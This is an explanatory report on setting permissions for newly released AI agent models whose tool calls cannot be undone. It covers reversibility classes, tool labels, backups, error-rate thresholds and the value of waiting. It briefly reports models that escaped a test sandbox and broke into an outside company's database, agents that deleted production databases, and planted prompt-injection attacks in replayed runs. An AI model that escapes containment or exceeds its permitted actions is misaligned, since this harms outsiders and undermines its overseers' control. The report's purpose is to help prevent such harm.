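# Deploying untested AI models where their actions cannot be undone

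## The decision, and the example used throughout

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act on files, accounts, machines or people as well as write text. Companies use agents to write software, pay invoices, answer customers and maintain databases. An agent's model can be replaced, and developers release new ones every few months. Each time, someone at the organisation running the agent has to decide what the new model is allowed to do.

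The decision is which actions the agent may take alone and which a person must approve first. In practice, three things are already fixed by then: the model version, its tools (a mail account, a payment system, a database) and the place of use, such as a company's finance office or its web servers.

When errors are easy to repair, an organisation can let the model work, watch it, and correct it as it goes. An action is irreversible if the people responsible cannot undo its effects with the means they have. Correcting the model as it goes doesn't work for such actions, because the first error already does the damage. The organisation therefore needs evidence for trusting the model before it acts. A new model usually has little such evidence, perhaps some test results and little or no experience in real use.

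### Agents, tool calls and permissions

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The definition above is close to that one.

A tool call is one action that the agent takes through a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, each tool has a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To delete a file, the model writes the name of the delete tool and the file's location. A program outside the model deletes the file and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses the next call itself, based on the user's request and whatever it has read so far. A person may never see the individual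 calls. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a warning that a person should always be able to deny a call, but this is only a recommendation, and the protocol does not specify how to ask for approval.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that when a chatbot makes a mistake, the user can notice it and discard the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. When an agent, a model that can use tools, makes a mistake, it changes something outside the conversation, and that change remains after the conversation ends. The paper cites a type of failure catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deletes the entire database table. The tool works as designed, but the agent has chosen the wrong call. Later calls may then build on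 that one, because the agent carries its assumptions forward from step to step.

A permission is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, about what an agent may do, with which tools, and whether a person must approve first. According to the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an instruction in the prompt affects what the model tries to do but not what the program around it allows. Blocking the delete tool therefore sets a permission, while writing "never delete customer data" in the prompt only makes a request. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes one setting in which a person reviews every action and another that skips approval prompts, and a rule that denies a tool applies in every setting.

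Most organisations will want something in between. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a workbench for scientific computing in which, at the *approve* level, the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its configuration could alter its permissions. It must also ask before submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

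Approval is a matter of authority as well as safety. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, separates the agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to allow it. For example, the agent may prepare a large payment, but a person must approve it before it is sent. A refusal ends the operation. If nobody answers in time, the operation ends or stays on hold, depending on the rule the organisation set beforehand.

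Designers must also decide how much to ask a person to approve at once. Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about a single command or call at a time, while academic designs tend to ask for approval of a whole plan or at checkpoints. Asking about every call takes time, and it can also make approval less careful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma that people start to click "approve" by reflex when they see too many prompts, but miss the call that does irreversible damage when they see too few. It recommends blocking some actions outright, letting low-risk ones pass, and sending the rest to a person. That helps only if someone has worked out which actions to block, allow, or send for approval.

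### Three stages of deployment

A developer has to decide what permissions to give a model well before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the developer keeps the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate it from everything outside. During internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model for their work while the developer tests its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what the people in charge of it intend) and monitors it closely. External deployment is release to customers, which adds concerns about misuse by strangers and the number of users.

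The first two stages have already harmed outsiders. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article on the news site Transformer, reported that OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. They had broken into a database of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI tools and was also hosting the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

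Someone has to decide about tools and approvals at every stage. Before release, the developer decides, with full access to the model and its test results. After release, much of the decision passes to the customer, who knows about the model's testing mainly from what the developer has published. But the customer is often the only party who knows what the tools are connected to.

### What "untested" means

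Almost all models are tested in some way before they reach customers. When setting permissions, however, a model should be considered untested if there is little or no evidence from the kind of use planned for it. High scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) do not change this if the tasks involved other tools, shorter runs, or a simulated company where deleting the customer list does no real damage. The same model can therefore be well tested for one job and untested for another.

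In Anthropic's study of its customers, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled tool calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. A model may therefore have made millions of calls but very few in, for instance, the work of a customs broker. The length of runs matters too. In Claude Code the median turn, the stretch for which the model works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. An operator who plans to leave an agent alone for twelve hours learns little from a record of such short turns. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with a model trained for long tasks, whose internal use revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed.

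### Capability, reliability and repair

People who ask whether a model is good enough to act alone often conflate three separate things. Capability is whether the model can do the task at all. Reliability is how consistently it does what it should in stated conditions, and how bad its failures are. Whether a mistake can be repaired depends on the action and its surroundings: whether there is a backup, whether the bank holds the payment for a day, whether the recipient is willing to send the money back.

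Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. They divide it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety, which here means only that failures are limited in severity. They hold that all four are independent of capability, so a very capable model can be erratic while a weaker one is highly dependable within a narrow range of tasks.

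An average score does not show whether an agent fails predictably. Two agents that each complete 90 out of 100 tasks get the same benchmark score, even if one fails the same ten tasks every time and the other fails a different ten on every run. An operator can give the predictable agent only the 90 tasks it completes, but cannot give the erratic agent any task with the same confidence. The score also does not show whether the ten failures were badly formatted dates or deleted files.

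*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats repair as a separate question, alongside capability, severity and authorisation, because permission to call a tool does not mean that anyone can reverse the result. One of its examples is a private file that may be recoverable from a saved copy, though restoring the copy can erase what a colleague has written since. Another is a public message, which readers may still remember after the agent deletes it.

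The people who build the tools largely determine whether an action can be undone, before any model makes a call. In the system that *CoAgent* (2026) describes, a tool that deletes a database first saves the structure and the rows so that a prepared script can restore them. No such script can reverse external mail or payments. Whether a deletion can be undone can also depend on how it is made. At the cloud provider Railway, a deletion from the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the programming interface ran at once with no undo. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported this difference after a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a supplier to car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database lists the incident under 24 April 2026.

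A company can therefore reduce the harm an unreliable model does by keeping better backups, without changing the model. A more capable model does not, by itself, make any irreversible action reversible.

### A company with a new model

This report uses the example of a company whose operations agent keeps stock records, matches invoices, writes to suppliers, pays bills and deletes old files. The company and its figures are invented, except for the share of irreversible calls, 0.8 per cent, which is Anthropic's estimate for tool calls by its customers' agents.

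| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | 100,000 a month |
| Irreversible calls among them | 800 a month (0.8 per cent) |
| Record of the present model | 8 months, 6,400 irreversible calls, no serious error |
| Record of its successor | none |
| A person's check of one call | $4 |
| Average cost of a wrong call, if irreversible | $50,000 |
| Average cost of a wrong call, if reversible | $200 |

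The successor came out last week, and the test results its developer has published look better than the old model's. It has not yet made any calls at this company. The company has to decide whether to let the new model make the 800 irreversible calls a month alone, now or later, or have a person check each one. It could also keep the old model for those calls and use the new one for the rest.

At $4 of a person's time per check, checking all 100,000 calls would cost $400,000 a month, which is why the company wants an agent that does most things unattended. Checking only the irreversible ones would cost $3,200, which alone gives the company little reason ever to stop. But checks also cause delays, such as a supplier waiting over a weekend for a payment, and the person may no longer be checking carefully by the five-hundredth prompt of the month.

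The $50,000 also needs some care, because it averages over wrong calls whose costs differ widely. Sending a reminder to the wrong customer may require an apology, while losing an archive and its last copy could cost many times the average. The table also leaves out how often the new model will make a wrong call in this job, which is the figure the company would most like to have.

### The order of the work

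The company first sorts the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them, because until then it does not know which calls make up the 800. Then it sets the error rate it can accept for those calls. It must set this rate before the tests, or the people who want the new model will be tempted to choose one that the results already meet.

The company then tests the new model in conditions where a wrong call does no damage. Next, it looks at experience in real use and asks how many calls without an error would be strong evidence, and whether 6,400 is a large or small number. Because the old model made those calls, the company must also judge how much the new model, its tools and its use differ from what the record covers, and how much of the record still applies.

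The company can use these answers to widen the new model's permissions in stages, starting with actions whose damage it knows how to repair and withdrawing permissions when something goes wrong. It may decide to withhold some permissions, such as the power to delete the company's backups, even from a model that has run for years without a serious error.

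## Sorting a model's actions by whether they can be undone

Whether a call by the company's agent is one of the 800 irreversible ones depends on what it changes and what the company could do about the change afterwards. The tool's name is a poor guide to this. A "delete" tool may only move a file to a folder where it stays for a month, and an "update" tool may overwrite the only copy of a price list.

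Researchers studied whether actions can be undone before language models used tools. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it, according to the history in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, added two ideas that Waghmare and Sufi cite as forerunners of their own work. The first is the learned reset, in which the agent learns to return to its starting state as well as to do its task, and so learns to avoid states it cannot reliably leave. The second, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states unreachable. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room is penalised because it can't make the vase whole again. Both ideas suit agents that learn by trial and error. A company cannot safely learn that way whether it can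 recover its archive, so people have to work out beforehand which tool calls can be undone and write this down.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes, R0 to R4. The examples below are calls they ran on Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and on SQLite, a small database.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|
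| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Read rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact prior state | Save a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a known and limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear Git's list of changes chosen for the next version | Ask every time |
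| R4, irreversible | No known means | Overwrite rows in a database without a saved copy | Never act alone |

Clearing Git's list of staged changes can erase a programmer's choice to stage only some of the changes in a file, because adding the file again stages all of them. Creating a table is R2 rather than R1 because deleting it can leave a small internal table behind, a difference most owners would accept. Overwriting the rows is R4 because SQLite commits the change before the tool returns, leaving no open transaction to roll back.

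The classifier assigns each class as if the tool works and does what the agent asked. A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and a call that the classifier does not recognise gets R4. The class also depends on the call's inputs, because the same tool may preview an edit or make it. Rules that lower a class have to be narrow. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can still call a function that writes data.

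R1 needs the most care because it lets the agent change things without asking. A call belongs there only if it meets three requirements. First, someone must have saved the full prior state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. Second, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state with the authority they already have and without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A bank statement meets only the first requirement, because it records the old balance but doesn't bring any money back.

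This sorting does not measure how much harm a call does. A known fee may compensate for a wrongly cancelled order, but the cancellation may still stop a factory for a week.

### Four classes and a principle about cost

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme, with four classes, to handle users who change their mind while an agent is halfway through a job. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when a newly created file is deleted. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable. For irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive.

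The scheme has no separate class for changes that only a person or an outside body can repair, which Waghmare and Sufi put in R3. The two papers also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through on-screen windows, takes the same view of a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another supplier's prices. Someone setting permissions has to decide before knowing what the email will contain, so the stricter class is safer.

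Zhai and colleagues use their classes to derive a principle about the cost of correcting an action that conflicts with what the user now wants. Undoing an idempotent action costs nothing. Undoing a reversible action costs as much as performing its inverse, which is usually a small cost. A compensable action carries a compensation cost above zero, which no algorithm can avoid. After an irreversible action, the agent can no longer satisfy the new request in full. Each case follows directly from the definition of its class, but the principle is still useful for deciding what to improve. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only a change to the tools or the workflow lowers these costs.

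They also tested a method that uses the classes when the user changes the request. The agent goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, compensates from there and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, across this and four other policies, the method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, against 11.41 for starting again from scratch. Result quality was about the same, at 3.07 against 3.17 out of 5. But the tools were simulated and already classified, and in a real company assigning the classes is a large part of the work.

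### How far to trust a label

In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Its author can attach four labels to each tool, which state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A tool without labels counts as one that writes, may make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and reaches outside parties.

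"Destructive" here means the opposite of "additive", not "irreversible". Sending a message destroys nothing, but the message can't be recalled. The labels are also only hints. A server can label a tool as read-only and then use it to delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns against basing any decision about tool use on labels from an untrusted server.

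Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own classes. They had drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 servers, with help from an AI system:

| Class | Share of tools, rounded | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 62% | 333 |
| R1, restorable | 6% | 31 |
| R2, compensable | 3% | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | 7% | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | 21% | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. The table counts tools rather than calls and rates each tool by the broadest effect it can have, so it does not show that a fifth of what agents do is irreversible.

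The protocol's labels could be translated into a class for 481 of the tools, and for 118 of these the class differed from the draft's. The labels gave the higher class for 85 tools and the lower for 33. Some of the disagreement was inevitable, because no combination of labels means "compensable". Ten tools are more worrying, because their own labels describe them as read-only while the draft puts them in R4. For 20 tools, an operator who relied on the labels would have skipped an approval that the draft required, and for 41 the operator would have asked for one that the draft did not require.

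The draft may also be wrong. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 (50.7 per cent) matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. He approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so he was not an independent judge. At least one proposal was mistaken, since it rated a browser search tool as having no effect although the tool has an option that writes the results to a file. The match rate therefore doesn't show how accurate the draft is. The direction of the disagreement is still informative, because only one of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable kept that class after the review. The reviewer and the draft differed over whether outsiders might have seen the change and who was able to reverse it, which are two of the three requirements for R1. A company should therefore test every claim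 that an action is restorable by trying the restoration.

The paper also estimates how often a gate based on the classes would stop an agent to require approval, using 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Some runs contained attacks, which were instructions planted in material the agent read. In 29 runs with a successful attack, the call that carried it out could be identified. A simple rule that requires approval before every write would have stopped 18 of those calls. The paper's gate, which also treats a call that can send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, would have stopped all 29. It would have caught the extra 11 only because it counts retrieving a web page as a way to leak data. On 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so sorting by reversibility did not reduce the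 number of prompts. Because nobody reran the agents, the replay cannot show what they would have done after a refusal.

Refusing calls automatically would avoid the prompts, but it can also block useful work. Kang and colleagues built a gate that looks for a way to undo each call and blocks the call if it finds none, or only a poor one. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the weaker models did better with the gate, while the two strongest did worse. The scores measure only task completion, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

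### When undoing destroys someone else's work

Restoring a saved copy can cause damage even when the copy is good. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used.

| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
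|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Works | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Works | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Merge, using the saved copy to separate the two edits | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone |

In Git and the database, trying to undo the agent's action could also remove other people's work. When a colleague had saved a later version in Git, the standard command for stepping back one version removed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place. When someone had added a row to a table the agent had created, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the starting state would have reported success.

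Another result in Git weakened the paper's draft classification of saving a version as R1. If the user was in the middle of merging two lines of work, the recommended undo lost the markers of the unfinished merge. When a closed browser tab was reopened, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

These were a few hand-picked cases on test files, and none involved two people writing at the same moment. They show that an undo command needs to check for later changes before it runs, but not how often recovery fails in real use.

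User reports suggest that recovery often fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known outcome and either confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 40 per cent were unrecoverable, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair and 31 per cent were easy to repair. People who repaired a file quickly probably seldom reported it, so these shares describe the worse cases.

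### Hard cases

A public message is R4 when the agent publishes it and remains R4 even if it is later deleted, because readers may remember it or have copied it. The class is less clear when an action sends a notice as a side effect, as when changing a delivery date automatically emails the supplier. Waghmare and Sufi rate such a call by whether someone can change the date back, but they admit that a reviewer who counts the notice would choose a higher class.

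If the agent charges a customer twice, the charge is usually compensable, because a refund returns the money at a known cost. But the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime, so having a refund tool does not prove that the cost is limited. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, the company needs that customer or the bank to cooperate to get the money back, which puts the call in R3 at best.

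Restoring an access setting doesn't always undo the effects of changing it. An administrator can close a shared folder as quickly as the agent opened it, but if someone copied the contents in between, the disclosure is irreversible. Removing access can also cause problems if the agent locks out the only person able to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi put all access changes in R3 for simplicity, and acknowledge that the class mixes quite different situations.

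A backup doesn't meet the requirement that someone has saved the prior state if the call that deletes the original also deletes the backup. This can happen when both are on the same disk or under the same account. The company should check whether the backup would survive every call the agent is allowed to make.

**Reversible steps can combine into an irreversible result.** Suppose an agent moves an archive to the recycle bin, then shortens the time files stay there from thirty days to one. Anyone can undo either step at the time, but a day later the archive is gone. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research showing that calls that are safe individually can do harm when an agent chains them. Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its least reversible step, which catches a single irreversible call among many harmless ones but misses the recycle-bin example, where every step is reversible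 on its own. To prevent such losses, either the classifier has to assess the combined effect of the steps, or the company has to keep the agent away from settings that recovery depends on.

### Making an irreversible action reversible

An organisation can often move a tool's calls to a lower class by changing the tool. The most direct way is to save the prior state first. Waghmare and Sufi let such a call count as R1 if the operator has declared what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and if the system confirms the copy before the call runs. When they made the copy unavailable in their file experiment, the call went back to R4 and the edit did not happen.

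A saved copy can miss some changes, depending on where the system makes it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose undo log records changes made through the agent's own file tools. The log can miss changes made by commands that the agent runs some other way, so the system also takes a snapshot of the project at each step that changes files. A saved copy may also not last long. *CoAgent*, the system whose tools save a database before deleting it, clears the saved material once the agent's session is final.

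With delayed deletion, the tool instead hides the data, and a separate process removes it later. Railway, for example, delayed deletions made from its dashboard by 48 hours. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or permanently delete the hidden data itself. Someone also has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm at once, 10 per cent noticed later, and 8 per cent had not noticed at all, excluding cases where the user's awareness was unknown.

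A third method is to hold the action as a draft. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo its own steps. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Mail and payments can be held in the same way, which gives a person or a second check time to catch errors, but they are no easier to undo once sent.

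The builder of a tool can also pair it with a compensating action, such as a cancellation for a booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's calls and, after a failure, runs the paired actions in reverse order. If it finds no pair for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. So if the builder forgot to pair a payment tool with a compensating action, the payment would remain in place after the rollback. Treating unknown calls as R4, as Waghmare and Sufi do, causes some unnecessary prompts but avoids this mistake.

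None of these methods reverses a disclosure. A company can change a leaked password to limit further damage, but it cannot take back what someone has already read or copied. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not let operators lower the class of a disclosure for any reason. Operators can only prevent a disclosure, either by holding the message before it is sent or by restricting where the agent can send data.

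### Ten calls at the company

When the company sorts its agent's work, it counts both R3 and R4 as irreversible, because it cannot rely on a bank or a supplier to help it recover. The company and the monthly counts are invented.

| Call | Calls a month | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stock level | 70,000 | R0 | Changes nothing |
| Compare an invoice with its order | 20,000 | R0 | Changes nothing |
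| Correct a stock record | 6,000 | R1 | The system keeps the old value |
| Write an unsent draft to a supplier | 2,600 | R1 | Nobody outside sees it |
| Place an order with a fixed cancellation fee | 600 | R2 | The fee is known |
| Pay a bill | 140 | R3 | Recovery needs the bank or the recipient |
| Change access to a shared folder | 10 | R3 | Someone may use the access first |
| Email a supplier | 340 | R4 | Disclosure |
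| Post a notice on the public website | 10 | R4 | Disclosure |
| Delete an old file permanently | 300 | R4 | No copy remains |

The last five rows add up to the 800. They also show why a company should count calls as well as tools. Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, which is four in ten here. They infer that at least the remaining share of an agent's actions will carry an unavoidable cost if the user changes their mind. Here that would be at least six in ten, or 60,000 calls a month. The inference holds only if an agent uses every tool about equally often. This agent uses its riskiest tools least, so the actual figure is 1,400, made up of the 600 orders and the 800 irreversible calls.

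The 300 deletions are the easiest to change. The company replaces the delete tool with one that moves files to a separate store for thirty days, and gives the agent no way to empty the store or shorten the period. The files remain complete, the company's own staff can restore them, and no outsider is involved. The deletions now meet the requirements for R1, and the number of irreversible calls falls from 800 to 500. At $4 a check, that saves $1,200 a month.

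The saving depends on someone noticing mistakes within the thirty days. Suppose one in ten wrong deletions goes unnoticed until the file is gone. By the company's figures, a reversible error costs $200 and an irreversible one $50,000, so the average wrong deletion costs 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,180. That is about a tenth of the old cost but still about 26 times the cost of a reversible error. The company can reduce the average cost further by having someone read the list of files each week before the store removes them.

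The 340 emails stay in R4 however long the company holds them as drafts. The payments might move out of R4 if the bank allowed cancellation until the next morning, but a day is a short time to notice a wrong invoice. For now the company has 500 irreversible calls a month, and 490 of them are emails, payments or changes to access.

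## Setting the acceptable risk when an error cannot be undone

The company now knows which of its agent's calls it cannot undo, but it still has to decide how often the new model may get them wrong before a person should check every one. To keep the original figures, suppose the company has not yet moved its deletions to the thirty-day store, so the agent still makes 800 irreversible calls a month, or 9,600 a year.

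### The break-even error rate

When the agent acts alone, the company saves the cost of a check on every call and pays for every error that the check would have caught. Let s be the saving per call, L the loss per error and p the error rate. Acting alone is cheaper on average as long as p × L is less than s, so the break-even error rate is

p* = s / L

The highest acceptable error rate is 4/50,000, or 1 in 12,500, for irreversible calls and 4/200, or 1 in 50, for reversible ones. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 calls therefore has one-twentieth of the acceptable error rate for reversible calls but 12.5 times the acceptable rate for irreversible ones, a difference that a single error rate for the whole agent would hide.

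The formula assumes that the person catches every error. If the person catches only 70 per cent, a check prevents an average loss of 0.7 × $50,000 = $35,000 per wrong call, and the break-even rate rises to 4/35,000, or 1 in 8,750. A careless checker makes it easier to justify letting the model act alone because the alternative, checking its calls, has become less effective. At 1 in 8,750, the company loses an average of $5.71 per call without checks. With them, it spends $4 on the check and loses an average of $1.71 to missed errors, for the same total. A company in this position might do better to improve its checks than to drop them.

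Other assumptions matter just as much. Waiting for approval may cost money, which adds to the saving from acting without it. Errors may also harm suppliers or customers in ways the company's accounts don't record, which adds to the loss.

| Case | Saving per call | Loss a check prevents, per wrong call | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible call | $4 | $200 | 1 in 50 |
| Irreversible call, every error caught | $4 | $50,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
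| The same, but 70 per cent of errors caught | $4 | $35,000 | 1 in 8,750 |
| The same, every error caught, and delay costs $6 a call | $10 | $50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, no cost of delay, and outsiders lose a further $150,000 | $4 | $200,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The acceptable error rates for irreversible calls differ by a factor of ten depending on the assumptions, and a sensible manager could defend any of them. The company therefore has to set both the assumptions and the rate before the tests.

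### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the model's error rate is exactly 1 in 12,500. If errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 9,600 calls a year, the chance of at least one error is about 54 per cent. The company expects 0.77 errors a year, costing $38,400, which is also what a year of checks would cost. But the actual cost varies from year to year. In 46 years out of 100 there are no errors, and the company saves the full $38,400 it would have spent on checks. In about 18 out of 100 it pays for two or more errors. To bring the chance of any error down to 1 per cent a year, the model would need an error rate of about 1 in 955,000. Making fewer irreversible calls also lowers the risk. Moving the deletions to the store would leave 6,000 calls a year and cut the chance of an error from 54 to 38 per cent.

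Errors by one model are often not independent. A model that misreads one supplier's invoices may pay all of them wrongly. If errors always came in batches of ten, at the same average rate, the chance of a bad year would fall from 54 to about 7 per cent, but a bad year would cost at least half a million dollars. A long period without errors would then be weaker evidence of safety than the company might think.

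The $50,000 cost per error is also an average. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors cost $20,000 each and the other costs $3 million, enough to end the company. The break-even error rate is practically the same as if every error cost $50,000, but a model with that error rate would have about a 7 per cent chance of ending the company within ten years.

### Ceilings on severity

Average losses are a sensible guide for a company that can keep operating after an error. A company that saves $38,400 a year can earn back a $50,000 loss, but it can't recover from an error that closes it. Its own loss is also limited to what it owns. Creditors, staff and customers bear the rest, which the company leaves out of its calculation.

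For errors that cannot be undone, the company needs to limit the worst result that an unattended call may have, whatever the model's error rate. The tools have to enforce this limit. A payment tool might refuse any unattended payment above $10,000, and stop making unattended payments once they reach $30,000 in a day, in case the model repeats a mistake. Calls above the limit go to a person even if the model has never made an error.

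Harm to people who never agreed to the risk is another reason for a ceiling. If the agent sends one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the average offsets that supplier's loss against the company's savings, which the supplier does not share. Adding the supplier's loss to L, as in the last row of the table, makes the sum more complete but does not obtain anyone's consent. Requiring consent for every small risk to outsiders would be unworkable, since a company could not even send out a delivery van. A ceiling leaves small risks alone and stops only those unattended calls whose worst result the company could not put right. Setting its exact level requires a judgement about what one party may impose on another, which a break-even formula cannot provide.

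Safety engineers have long permitted lower failure rates for more severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues report that SIL 4, the strictest grade in an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. They also cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have one such error per century on average.

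The company can borrow the method behind these numbers, which is to start from how bad the outcome is and how often anyone could tolerate it, then work back to a rate per call. It should not simply copy the numbers. The aviation figure is a rate per hour, which has no natural equivalent for an agent that makes calls in bursts. The yearly risk also depends on how many calls the agent makes. If the company permitted an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per call, it would still have about a 9 per cent chance of an error each year.

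Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time. Instead, they set a hard constraint that safety must not worsen. Their separate safety score is still an average. It multiplies the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4 per cent of tasks therefore gets the same score as one with high-severity violations in 1 per cent. For irreversible calls, the company should look at each high-severity violation individually.

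### The value of waiting

The break-even rate compares letting the agent act alone with checking its calls indefinitely. The company can also wait, learn more about the model and decide later. Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed a decision to develop land that nobody could later restore, and objected to treating uncertain environmental damage as if it were certain. Claude Henry published a closely related argument that year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

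Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. In the first, the owner either develops the land for good or leaves it alone. At the start of the second, an owner who has left it alone learns θ, the condition on which its future value depends, and can choose again. Let B(0, θ) be the second-period benefit of leaving the land alone and B(1, θ) that of developing it. An owner who expects to learn θ values the second period at

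E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}]

because they will pick the better use once they know. An owner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages values it at

max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The first amount is always at least as large as the second. The difference is the quasi-option value, which does not depend on risk aversion.

Suppose developing a piece of land earns $10 million in the first period, then either gains $60 million or loses $40 million in the second, with equal chances. Untouched land earns nothing. Developing now is worth 10 + 30 − 20 = $20 million on average. Waiting and developing only if the news is good is worth half of 60, or $30 million. An owner who considers only the average second-period return values waiting at 30 − 20 = $10 million and develops at once. This owner has undervalued waiting by $20 million, which is the quasi-option value.

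If the first-period gain were $25 million, developing now would be worth $35 million and would be the right choice, even though it is just as permanent. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) makes the same point with a very similar model. It quotes Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility lowers an action's benefits, which are then weighed against its costs as usual, rather than ruling the action out.

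According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, waiting has value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher adds that the decision-maker must learn something during the delay and still be free to act on it. A company that holds back a new model for three months without testing it or reading about other users' experience loses the use of the model for that time and gains nothing in return.

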